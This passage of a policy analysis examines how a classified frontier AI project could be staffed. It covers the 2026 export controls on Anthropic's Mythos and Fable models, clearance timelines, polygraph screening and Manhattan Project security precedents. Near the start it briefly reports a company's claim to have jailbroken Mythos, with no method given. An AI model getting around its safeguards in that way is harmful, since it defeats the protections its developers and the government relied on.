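The government gave several reasons. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that, according to the letter, Lutnick also feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would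 use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that no interagency review had taken place and the law did not require one.

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It said applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis, and whether the Commerce Department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

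The order was the first time the Commerce Department had treated access to a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

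On June 26 Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he approved access for more than 100 US institutions, and that the exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The letter easing the restrictions did not mention Fable 5, so that model stayed restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew all the controls. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

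None of the reasons officials gave publicly concerned Anthropic's staff, and none of the commitments Sobhan lists concerned hiring or vetting. The lockout of foreign employees looks mostly like a side effect of using the deemed-export rule to address a worry about customers and foreign spies. But some officials had wanted that result. According to Just Security, The Information reported that the administration had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, and dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

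A lab can't easily do without the foreign staff it would lose under such a rule, as Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* on the night of the order. Commerce seems to have accepted this when it exempted Anthropic's staff before lifting the controls. Albergotti went too far in arguing that the rule, if extended to other labs, could make developing frontier models illegal because so many foreigners work on them. Companies could apply for licenses, and green-card holders could keep working.

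The episode restricted foreign staff much less than a classified project would. It covered two finished models for 18 days at most, and foreign employees could still use Anthropic's other models. Classification would also exclude green-card holders and would cover methods as well as models. Restoring access would be harder. Lutnick readmitted Anthropic's foreign staff to Mythos 5 with one clause in a letter. In a project classified at Secret, each of them would need a separate LAA, and at Top Secret none of them could get one.

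## How long does it take to clear a researcher?

A researcher who is a US citizen can apply for a clearance, but a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, about eight months, according to the latest figures. That excludes the separate approvals for SCI and SAPs. The government could cut a good part of this wait if it were in a hurry, but it would have more trouble doing so for researchers with family abroad or recent drug use.

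### From sponsorship to the first day

Suppose a researcher born in Ohio works on training algorithms at a San Francisco lab. She can't apply for a clearance on her own. A government agency has to need her for classified work, either as its own employee or through a contract with her company, which would then need a facility clearance. The government pays for her clearance either way. A first Top Secret clearance costs $5,000 or more, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by the think tank LawAI of how the government could bring in outside experts during an emergency.

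A researcher first fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, drug use and debts. The government is replacing it with a simpler form, but collected only about 300 of the new ones between April and June 2026. Agency officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that people usually take three to ten days to fill in an application and two to five more to fix mistakes. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) finds errors in about 5 percent of applications, while the US Agency for International Development found them in half.

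Investigators then check her account against records and interview people who know her, including relatives, colleagues, former employers and neighbors. When they finish, an adjudicator weighs the findings. DCSA performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations and, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions.

A favorable decision makes her eligible for Top Secret information, but a frontier project would probably also involve SCI or a SAP. The agency or program that controls that information decides whether to admit her, and some require a polygraph first. LawAI's interviews suggest a Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six months and often close to a year or more. People who join an intelligence agency directly wait nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security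 Clearance Process*. Some of those agencies also require a psychological or medical exam, and an existing clearance may not shorten the wait.

The government keeps checking a researcher after she gets access. Investigators used to review cleared people every five years, but computers now search records continuously and alert security staff to anything new. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that about 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract or special access program, and companies told the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency that they have no reliable timeline for resolving alerts. That could be a nuisance in a project split into compartments, where researchers would need to change teams often.

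### What the 243 days measure

DCSA presented the 243-day figure to an advisory committee on industrial security, and ClearanceJobs reported it in the summer of 2026. The average case spent 20 days in initiation (getting a complete application to the investigators), 97 in investigation and 126 in adjudication. A first Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 in adjudication. Classifying the work at Secret would therefore save only about six weeks.

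Adjudicators take almost as long to decide Secret cases as Top Secret ones, even though Secret investigations are lighter and give them less to read. This is probably because finished files spend most of those four months waiting for review.

Older figures look much better, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. In 2004 Congress told agencies to measure the fastest 90 percent. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, switched to counting every case in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June 2026. DCSA's investigations for high-risk jobs, the category that includes Top Secret, averaged 67 days that quarter under the old method and 82 under the new one.

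If those two numbers cover the same cases, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months, in investigation alone.

| Source | Which cases | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClearanceJobs | First Top Secret, contractor employees, all cases, reported summer 2026 | 243 days |
| Performance Accountability Council | High-risk jobs, whole government, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 148 days |
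| Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting* | First Top Secret, whole government, fastest 90%, January–March 2025 | 206 days |
| U.S. Intelligence Community | New hires at intelligence agencies, including any polygraph | 9–12 months |

The first two rows cover different people and different shares of the cases, so the three-month difference between them doesn't show that the wait grew that much in one season. On the old method, the government-wide wait fell by about two months in a year, from 206 days to 148. The goal at the start of that year was 114 days, as Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in February 2026. The current target is 75 days. ClearanceJobs writes that contractors' waits are still rising, though it warns that the change of method rules out a direct comparison.

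Even the older figures on clearance times were often wrong. GAO checked 42 statistics from the spring of 2024 and found 36 inaccurate, 30 because of the same mistake at DCSA. DCSA should have excluded only the slowest tenth of cases overall before averaging each phase, but it also excluded the slowest tenth within each phase. Each average therefore covered a different group of cases and came out too low. For one agency, initiation appeared to take 28 days instead of 36. DCSA made this mistake from fiscal year 2020 through 2024 and has since fixed it, so trends that reach back before October 2024 are unreliable.

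GAO also found that as many as 15 days went uncounted, because the clock started only when the applicant submitted the form and stopped while the applicant corrected it. Officials planned to count that time from fiscal year 2026. GAO's sample of seven agencies was not designed to represent the whole government, but those agencies report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. GAO lists all four of its recommendations for better data as still open.

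The Performance Accountability Council's newer reports give two figures for high-risk investigations in January to March 2026. The Council first announced that they were down to 57 days "by the end of the quarter", but its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. The 57-day figure may describe only the final weeks. Both figures cover the fastest 90 percent of investigations.

### What would slow or sink an AI researcher's case

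Drug use is probably the most common problem a lab's American-born staff would have getting cleared. LawAI found that adjudicators often treat illegal drug use in the 365 days before an application as disqualifying. That includes psychedelics and marijuana, even though most states have legalized marijuana for at least some purposes. Some agencies tolerate almost no earlier use, while others discount anything from several years ago. Some experts told LawAI that an agency can occasionally waive the problem for someone it badly needs, but they described no consistent standard for doing so.

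The one-year rule is easier to deal with if people know about it in advance. A lab that expected classified work could tell its staff a year ahead, and those who stopped using drugs would have a better chance of being cleared. A government that announced a project and wanted people on site within months would lose some of them. Hiding past use would be worse than disclosing it, because dishonesty on the form is itself a security concern.

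Foreign contacts can also lead to a denial, for the same reasons as the parents in Shanghai, but more often they will slow the case down. Investigators have to establish who each relative is, what they do and how often the applicant speaks to them, and they have fewer ways to check answers about people in other countries. Many researchers would have such contacts. Based on the doctorate figures used earlier, between 30 and 60 percent of the US citizens at a frontier lab would be naturalised, depending on the staff's ages. Citizens by birth can have foreign spouses and in-laws too.

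Debt would cause fewer problems than usual, because frontier researchers are well paid. Investigators pull a credit report mainly to look for debts that could make someone vulnerable to bribery or pressure. The national guidelines, SEAD 4, also cover unpaid taxes and wealth that the applicant can't explain, so cryptocurrency could matter. SEAD 4, which took effect in 2017, has no separate rule for cryptocurrency, but an adjudicator would probably want to know where the coins came from and whether the applicant paid tax on the gains. The adjudicator might also treat an account on a foreign exchange like any other foreign financial interest. A researcher with good records could answer those questions, though gathering old trading records takes time.

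Company shares are more of a problem, because of conflict-of-interest rules rather than clearance rules. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher who joined a government-run project might have to sell her stake in the lab. LawAI notes that these rules generally don't apply to contractors' employees. The cleared contractor program would therefore be much easier to staff in this respect than a national project with researchers on the federal payroll.

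No one knows how many AI researchers would be denied a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's quarterly reports include waiting times and the number of pending cases, but not the denial rate. Even a government-wide denial rate would be a poor guide, because people who expect to be denied often don't apply, and few current applicants resemble the staff of a San Francisco AI company.

### Is the backlog the obstacle?

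The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA grew quickly in 2026, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 in the third fiscal quarter (April to June), according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A few months earlier, the council had expected the number to end the fiscal year below 100,000.

The increase came from the military and other agencies sending in many more requests, and from continuous checks on people who already had clearances, which produced more alerts for investigators to follow up. Follow-up cases tripled in the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. The council's main report gives a total of only 121,000 for the same period. It doesn't explain the gap, but the follow-up cases may account for most of it.

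A smaller inventory of open cases shortens the wait for an ordinary applicant, but only after a delay. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, the inventory fell by more than half, from 244,000 to 109,000, yet the average wait for high-risk jobs rose slightly, from 199 days to 205. It fell to 148 days the following quarter. The delay was probably because DCSA was finishing its oldest cases first, and an old case raises the average when it closes.

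The backlog matters much less for AI researchers. Clearing 3,000 people, roughly ten times the core team that Aschenbrenner imagines, would add about 2 percent to an inventory of 152,000 cases. DCSA handled about 142,000 first-time high-risk cases in the year to March 2026, so 3,000 more would take about eight days at that pace. At $5,000 each, they would cost around $15 million, less than many AI companies spend on a single training run.

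The researchers would need priority for clearances, and an important job doesn't guarantee it. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An AI project might get better treatment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, sets vetting policy for national security jobs and also runs the Super Intelligence Force, so few officials are better placed to give AI researchers priority.

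Prioritizing researchers would save the most time in adjudication, where the average contractor's file spends 126 days. If adjudicators took a researcher's file as soon as it arrived, a clean case might finish in under four months, with 20 days for initiation, 67 for investigation and a few weeks for the decision. This rough guess mixes figures for contractors with figures for the whole government.

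Someone still has to read each file. DCSA (2026) promised in its June strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision", while software sorts cases by risk and takes over low-value manual work. The government already automates decisions on some simple cases, but the rules the Performance Accountability Council describes apply to Secret-level investigations and moderate public trust jobs. A DCSA official said that month that the agency was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" before passing a case to a human. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, is more dramatic than the later figures, which still show an average of 97 days for a contractor's Top Secret investigation.

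New software is also unlikely to speed up clearances enough to help a project that starts soon. The Defense Department began building a new computer system for vetting in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz told Congress that the department now expects to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027, after spending $2.4 billion on this system and the older ones it will replace. The department plans to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031.

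Complex cases would be the hardest to speed up. They are a minority of the general caseload but could be the norm among naturalised researchers. If 1,000 of the 3,000 had close relatives abroad, giving them priority would let them skip the queue but would not make their investigations much simpler. It is reasonable to expect many of those investigations to take seven months, roughly the average for the slowest tenth. A manager who wanted a complete team on the first day would have to wait for these people, and some of them might be the lab's best researchers.

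### Starting before the process ends

The usual way to shorten the wait is temporary eligibility, often called an interim clearance. Officials review the applicant's form and run quick checks, such as searches of fingerprint records and the most informative databases. If nothing worrying turns up, the applicant can start work while the full investigation continues. Experts told LawAI that this can save several months, and one said the Defense Department had recently cut the time to issue an interim clearance to days or weeks.

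The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80 percent of people being vetted start work on a preliminary decision of this kind, and that for high-risk jobs the decision takes 24 days on average. Neither figure measures how quickly a researcher could get access to secrets. The 80 percent includes many government jobs that involve nothing classified, and only about half of the agencies sent in data. People can also start a job before they get access. Some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that, according to LawAI, the clearances are of little use.

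Interim clearances also go to the applicants who are easiest to clear, such as those whose forms raise no concerns and whose relatives live in the United States. An applicant who has a brother in China or recently used psychedelic mushrooms is likely to wait for the full process. A project that relied on interim clearances could open quickly, but its staff would be chosen partly for how easy they were to check.

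Letting researchers start before their full investigation is finished also creates a security risk, which is unusually high in frontier AI. If the investigation goes badly, officials can withdraw access to a building, a network or a file of model weights, but the researcher will still know any training method she learned in her first week. A sensible project might have new arrivals work on data pipelines or testing and withhold the main algorithmic secrets until the adjudicator has decided, but that would keep them from the work they were hired to do.

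### Clearing people in advance

LawAI's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, which would complete the slow clearance process before a crisis. The corps would recruit experts from companies, universities and research institutes and clear them, and they would keep their normal jobs until the government called them up. They would train together, perhaps twice a year. Once called up, they would serve as "special government employees", a status that allows up to 130 days of service a year and relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules. The government would pay them, and their employers could make up the difference from their usual salaries.

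LawAI proposes the corps for emergencies that would require experts for days or weeks, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. It doesn't propose using the corps to staff a permanent classified project, and the 130-day limit makes the corps unsuitable for that. But such a project could still draw on its members, perhaps several hundred researchers, who would already have been through the eight-month process and could move over quickly.

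Clinton's 1995 order lets agencies seek eligibility only for people with a demonstrable, foreseeable need for access, so the proposed reserve of people who might be useful one day would need careful justification or a change to the order. A contractor's clearance lapses after 24 months without access to classified information, so members would have to do some classified work or go through vetting again. Non-citizens would remain excluded, a problem LawAI acknowledges but leaves to others.

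Where the government puts the corps could also affect who joins. LawAI suggests placing it in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI center already tests frontier models. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a program run by Homeland Security, because of the department's bureaucracy and because they object to some of its work.

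LawAI also proposes a standing fast track for AI specialists, with extra money for investigators, interim clearances that give real access, and shorter or more consistent limits on past drug use. The drug rules are probably the easiest to change, since the director of national intelligence issues the guidelines that adjudicators apply. A fast track would need fewer new employees than the size of the backlog suggests, because AI researchers would be a small part of the caseload.

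Transferring an existing clearance can also take time. The Defense Department can accept a clearance from another part of the department within about two days. LawAI found that the same step can take weeks or months between agencies, even for someone who already has a higher clearance than the new job requires. A national project that combined staff from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would face this problem from the start. Clearing everyone through one agency, and requiring the others to accept its decisions, would avoid much of the delay.

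## What does a polygraph requirement add?

A security clearance, even at Top Secret, does not by itself require a polygraph. Researchers would face one only if the agency that controls the secrets requires it, so the government's choice of agency would affect how many of them are approved and how long they wait.

A polygraph charts a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. If the person reacts more strongly to questions about, say, spying than to control questions, the examiner treats that as a sign of lying. The exam also includes an interrogation, and some agencies care more about what people admit during it than about the charts.

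### Who faces which exam

*Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's government-wide polygraph policy, defines two screening exams. The counterintelligence-scope exam covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information (including to journalists), unreported foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to government systems. The full-scope exam also covers crime, drug use, and false answers on security forms. Researchers with family abroad would probably worry about either exam, while those who left past psychedelic use off their forms would mainly have to worry about the full-scope exam.

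Agency heads decide whether to require a polygraph. The NSA and the CIA give full-scope exams to applicants for staff jobs and to many contractors. The FBI has tested all its applicants since 1994, according to the Justice Department inspector general's review, *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice*. Some Special Access Programs require an exam and others don't. If the NSA goes ahead with clearances for code-breaking research and sponsors them itself, the researchers would probably have to take its polygraph. The same researchers might never have to take one if they worked at the Top Secret level for the Commerce Department.

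The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally prevents a lab from polygraphing its staff on its own initiative, but it lets the federal government test intelligence contractors' employees and any contractor employee whose duties involve Top Secret information or a Special Access Program. A researcher can refuse, but under the ODNI policy a refusal without reasonable cause may count against their eligibility for classified work in general. Agencies must accept each other's exams if the exam's type and age meet their own requirements.

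### What the test can detect

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research on polygraphs at the Energy Department's request. It estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime staged by the researchers. Only four also included the general questions that screeners ask. The review found one field study of real pre-employment screening, and that study was flawed.

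The committee concluded from this evidence that polygraphs can tell lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection", as long as the people tested have no training in beating them. Screening is almost certainly less accurate, because its questions are vaguer. A researcher who has discussed their work at a conference may not know the answer to "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?"

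A National Research Council committee measured polygraph accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person. The committee plotted 52 sets of laboratory results against curves with scores of 0.81 and 0.91. Its best-known table covers a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a score of 0.90, which the committee considered higher than real polygraphs could achieve.

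An examiner can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most spies, or a high one, to avoid failing most loyal people. The last two rows below scale the committee's figures to 1,000 researchers, one of whom is a spy.

| Group and threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal people who fail | Loyal people who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 employees, low threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
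| 10,000 employees, high threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |
| 1,000 researchers, low threshold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 160 | 839 |
| 1,000 researchers, high threshold | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 995 |

With the low threshold, 1,606 of the 10,000 employees fail, and 1,598 of those are loyal. Someone who fails has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, up from 0.1 percent before the test. With the high threshold, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access.

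In a project with 1,000 researchers and one spy, a low threshold for failing the test could therefore give an 80 percent chance of catching the spy but put 160 loyal people under suspicion. A higher threshold could put only four loyal people under suspicion, but the chance of catching the spy would fall to 20 percent. Frontier labs are attractive targets, so there may be more than one spy. Even with ten, the low threshold would catch eight of them along with about 158 loyal researchers, and 95 percent of those who failed would be innocent.

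Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually have a better test for people who screen positive. Polygraph examiners don't, which is why the committee said a failed exam should lead only to further investigation.

Errors might also be more common for some people than others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people can react the way liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. A Chinese-born researcher who expects the examiner to suspect her might therefore fail more often, though nobody has measured this among AI researchers. A trained foreign agent has the most reason to learn countermeasures, which are physical or mental tricks for altering the charts. The committee thought these could seriously undermine any value the screening has.

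### How many people fail

Published polygraph failure rates at government agencies range from about 3 percent to 60 percent or more. The agencies test different people on different questions, so no single rate applies to AI researchers.

The highest failure rates come from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which Congress requires to polygraph its law enforcement applicants. FedManager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes*, summarizing a 2024 GAO audit, reports that the pass rate rose from 25 to 40 percent, so 60 percent still don't pass. In an earlier investigation carried by The Durango Herald, the Associated Press asked police departments for comparable figures, and the eight that answered had an average failure rate of 28 percent. One CBP applicant said that he lost his conditional job offer after 12 hours of questioning, and that the examiner was troubled by his admission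 that he had once cheated on a high school test.

Polygraphs ended 339 applications for FBI special agent jobs and 825 for support jobs in fiscal year 2009. They were the most common reason for dropping an applicant, ahead of drugs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The figures don't include the number tested, so they don't give a failure rate.

The Defense Department's results look very different. In fiscal year 2002 it gave counterintelligence-scope exams to 8,512 people, and 8,245, or 97 percent, got a favorable result. Officials later cleared 247 of the other 267 and had not decided the last 20 cases when the department reported. According to *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, the department has published nothing comparable since. At those rates, about 31 of 1,000 researchers would not pass at first, and at least 29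 of them would eventually be cleared. But a program that fails so few people probably catches few spies other than those who confess.

The NSA and the CIA don't publish failure rates for their full-scope exams. At the average failure rate for police applicants, a project would lose 280 of every 1,000 researchers, but police applicants are a poor guide to people with doctorates in machine learning. A fair guess is that a project would lose at most a few percent of its researchers to a counterintelligence-scope exam and could lose several times as many to a full-scope exam, largely because of drug use.

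Agencies don't always act on polygraph results. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had hired 66 special agents and 11 intelligence analysts whose exams indicated deception, Government Executive (2023) reported. The agency's policy should have disqualified them for three years. Managers of an AI project that badly needed a particular researcher would also be tempted to overlook a failed exam.

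It is also hard to tell how much of an agency's hiring trouble comes from the polygraph. GAO's *CBP Recruitment, Hiring, and Retention* (2024) reports that the share of applicants who ended up in the job from 2018 to 2023 was 3.1 percent at the FBI and 7.4 percent at the DEA, which both use polygraphs, and 3.6 percent at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which doesn't.

### Waiting for an examiner

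Before 2025, some applicants to intelligence agencies waited six months to a year for a polygraph appointment, because there were too few examiners and some people needed several exams. Then the government offered its employees incentives to leave, and the number of certified examiners fell by about 30 percent, according to ClearanceJobs. Federal News Network reported an industry estimate that the whole polygraph step takes 30 days to 18 months. If a researcher's clearance took the average eight months and she then waited six months for an exam, she would start about 14 months after applying. An agency could shorten this by scheduling the exam during the background investigation.

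Priority would help here too. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, ran more than 43,000 polygraph exams in one year around 2010, according to another Federation of American Scientists page. Testing a thousand researchers would add about 2 percent to that.

Resolving a bad polygraph result takes much longer than running the test. The inspector general's 2018 review found that the FBI took an average of 357 days to resolve employees' cases after an unresolved result, according to HSToday. Those employees generally kept their access in the meantime, but in a sample of 12 applicants with unresolved results, the FBI hired none. Nearly all the researchers in a new AI project would be in the applicants' position.

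### The weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for polygraphing a large group of elite researchers is the Energy Department's program at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces the program to intelligence evidence that China had stolen weapons secrets. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national security information.

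In March 1999 the department began its first polygraph screening, of about 800 people. In August it proposed testing 3,000, and that fall Congress ordered it to test 13,000. After laboratory employees protested, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December that 800 would be enough. Congress disagreed and expanded the program again in 2000 to include everyone with SCI access. By 2003 the department was potentially responsible for testing more than 20,000 people.

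The scientists objected mainly that the test didn't work. A panel that the House intelligence committee convened in 2000 found "very negative" attitudes among laboratory staff, some of them reasoned and some not. The panel thought scientists were a special problem because they are most comfortable with precise, reliable techniques. It conceded that the polygraph isn't one, but still called it an essential part of counterintelligence.

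The National Research Council's findings gave the scientists' argument official backing. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed in April 2003 to keep the program anyway, and most of the public comments were critical. Both senators from New Mexico, home to two of the three weapons laboratories, objected, and one, Pete Domenici, said he was "appalled". That September the department proposed cutting the number of people subject to testing to about 4,500.

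The Department of Energy's final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), ended routine polygraph screening. Since then the department has tested people only if a review raises concerns about their foreign ties, if they are randomly selected, if it is investigating a specific incident, or if another agency requires the exam for shared work or a temporary posting. It expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. It can't deny anyone access solely because of a polygraph result, and its examiners may not ask about people's thoughts or beliefs.

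An AI project at Los Alamos could therefore avoid routine polygraphs under the Energy Department's own rules, but not if the NSA or the CIA joined as a partner and insisted on them.

There is much less evidence about recruitment and departures. Managers at the weapons laboratories told the department in 2003 that they worried about morale and hiring, and later commenters predicted that staff would leave. The National Research Council also warned that agencies could lose skilled people who failed the test or feared failing it. But neither the department's rule nor the Congressional Research Service's history gives a count of people who quit or turned down jobs. The dispute is good evidence that scientists dislike polygraphs and can organize against them, but weak evidence about how many would leave over one. AI researchers also have more options than nuclear weapons designers, many of whom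 had nowhere else to do that work.

### The agencies' defense

Intelligence officials mostly defend the polygraph as a way of getting people to talk. They consider it too effective at drawing out undisclosed information to give up, even if it is "not necessarily great at detecting lies" (Government Executive, 2022). A reaction on the chart gives the examiner a reason to ask for an explanation, and many people then volunteer something damaging. A congressional research office found in 1983 that NSA officials cared more about these admissions than about the test results. A 2011 study for the Defense Department concluded that polygraphs contribute "both quantitatively and qualitatively" to better security, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Intel Agencies Stand by Polygraph Procedures* (2012).

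The National Research Council accepted part of this. It thought polygraphs probably do produce admissions, discourage leaks and deter some bad applicants. But these effects depend on people believing that the test works, and AI researchers would be unusually hard to convince because many of them could work out the numbers in the committee's table for themselves.

Researchers who pass a polygraph on entry may have to take another at any time. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was testing staff on a large scale to find a leaker. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, drew on 27 years at the CIA to argue that such tests are more theater than fact. Software is unlikely to settle the argument soon. Critics told Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph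 analysis of trustworthiness?*, that using AI to detect deception from voices and faces has no scientific backing and would compound the errors.

The agencies' best argument for the polygraph is the admissions it produces, and for an AI project that argument favors the counterintelligence-scope exam. The project needs to know if a foreign official once offered a researcher money for information, but her admission that she took LSD two years ago would mostly give it a reason to lose her.

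## How did the Manhattan Project staff secret research?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual precedent for a classified AI project. It got several of its best scientists by overriding security rules, and the government reconsidered those decisions for much of the next decade.

American work on the bomb began in universities. Vannevar Bush, who ran the civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development, oversaw it until 1942. The Army then took charge and put General Leslie Groves in command. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Army guarded the site, but the University of California ran the laboratory under a contract, much as a company would in a cleared contractor program.

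### Scientists from enemy countries

Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, left Mussolini's Italy in 1938 and did not become a US citizen until 1944. In 1940 Vannevar Bush withheld information from him while the Army considered his case, as Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)*. After "a good deal of protest", the Army cleared him for a subordinate role in a small part of the work at Columbia University. In the summer of 1941 he and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who also did central work on reactors, still needed 90-day permits to travel inside the United States, and they could visit only cities on a list.

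Bush got Fermi full clearance in late 1942. He also used the case to argue that the bomb work needed its own security system, because the Army and Navy resisted clearing scientists like Fermi. Groves's organization had its own system, and in 1943 Oppenheimer could invite Fermi to three weeks of lectures on bomb design. Groves still had a bodyguard watch Fermi and go everywhere with him. According to a comment by the historian Stan Norris on Wellerstein's post, the bodyguard understood Italian and had orders to hide it.

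Hans Bethe, a refugee from Nazi Germany who became a US citizen in 1941, led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Wellerstein doubts that the project would have worked without its German, Hungarian and Italian scientists. Today's contractor rules would have denied Fermi, as a non-citizen, access to Top Secret information and the bomb's design.

In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, a leading American physicist, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy. In a letter reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he pointed out that the press was already speculating about fission, so a distrusted scientist might do less harm inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside it. The argument applies at least as well to AI researchers, who would know their lab's methods before a classified project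 began. This matters little in modern vetting because adjudicators decide whether a person is eligible, not whether that person would be more dangerous if excluded.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer took over Los Alamos in early 1943 with only an interim clearance. He had given money to Communist-supported causes in the 1930s, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. That June, Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, concluded that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

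Pash, the officer who distrusted Oppenheimer most, offered Groves three options: replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who could replace him, or warn him in person and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash recommended the third, which left Oppenheimer in charge, because he thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation.

Groves told his staff on July 15 to clear Oppenheimer, and on July 20 he put the order in writing. They were to do it "irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves testified in 1954 that his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him". He could overrule them because he was responsible for both security and finishing the bomb. He wrote later that no agency responsible only for security would have approved Oppenheimer.

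Clearances at Los Alamos were slow at first, so in September 1943 the laboratory began to supplement them by having staff vouch for each other's loyalty (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History*, 1961). Groves later admitted that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about them, and that others had seen secrets before their investigations were finished.

### Compartments and open discussion

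Groves thought compartmentalization was central to security. The Army organized employees into small teams and forbade them to discuss each other's work. Most workers at the production plants didn't know what they were making, and officials at one plant told workers there a plausible but false explanation.

The scientists going to Los Alamos objected to compartmentalization. Many had seen it obstruct other war research, and they expected problems that nobody could assign to one team in advance. Oppenheimer and the Army agreed that scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory in exchange for tighter restrictions outside it. Oppenheimer, not the military, controlled the exchange of information among his staff.

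Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium, open to anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. According to Hawkins and colleagues, people who attended regularly would have a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Speakers sometimes left out numbers that would have been useful to an enemy.

In return, staff gave up much of their private lives. Until the fall of 1944, they could not travel beyond the local area or contact outside friends, except for work or a personal emergency. The Army also censored their mail from December 1943. Many had asked for this because they suspected that someone was already secretly opening their letters.

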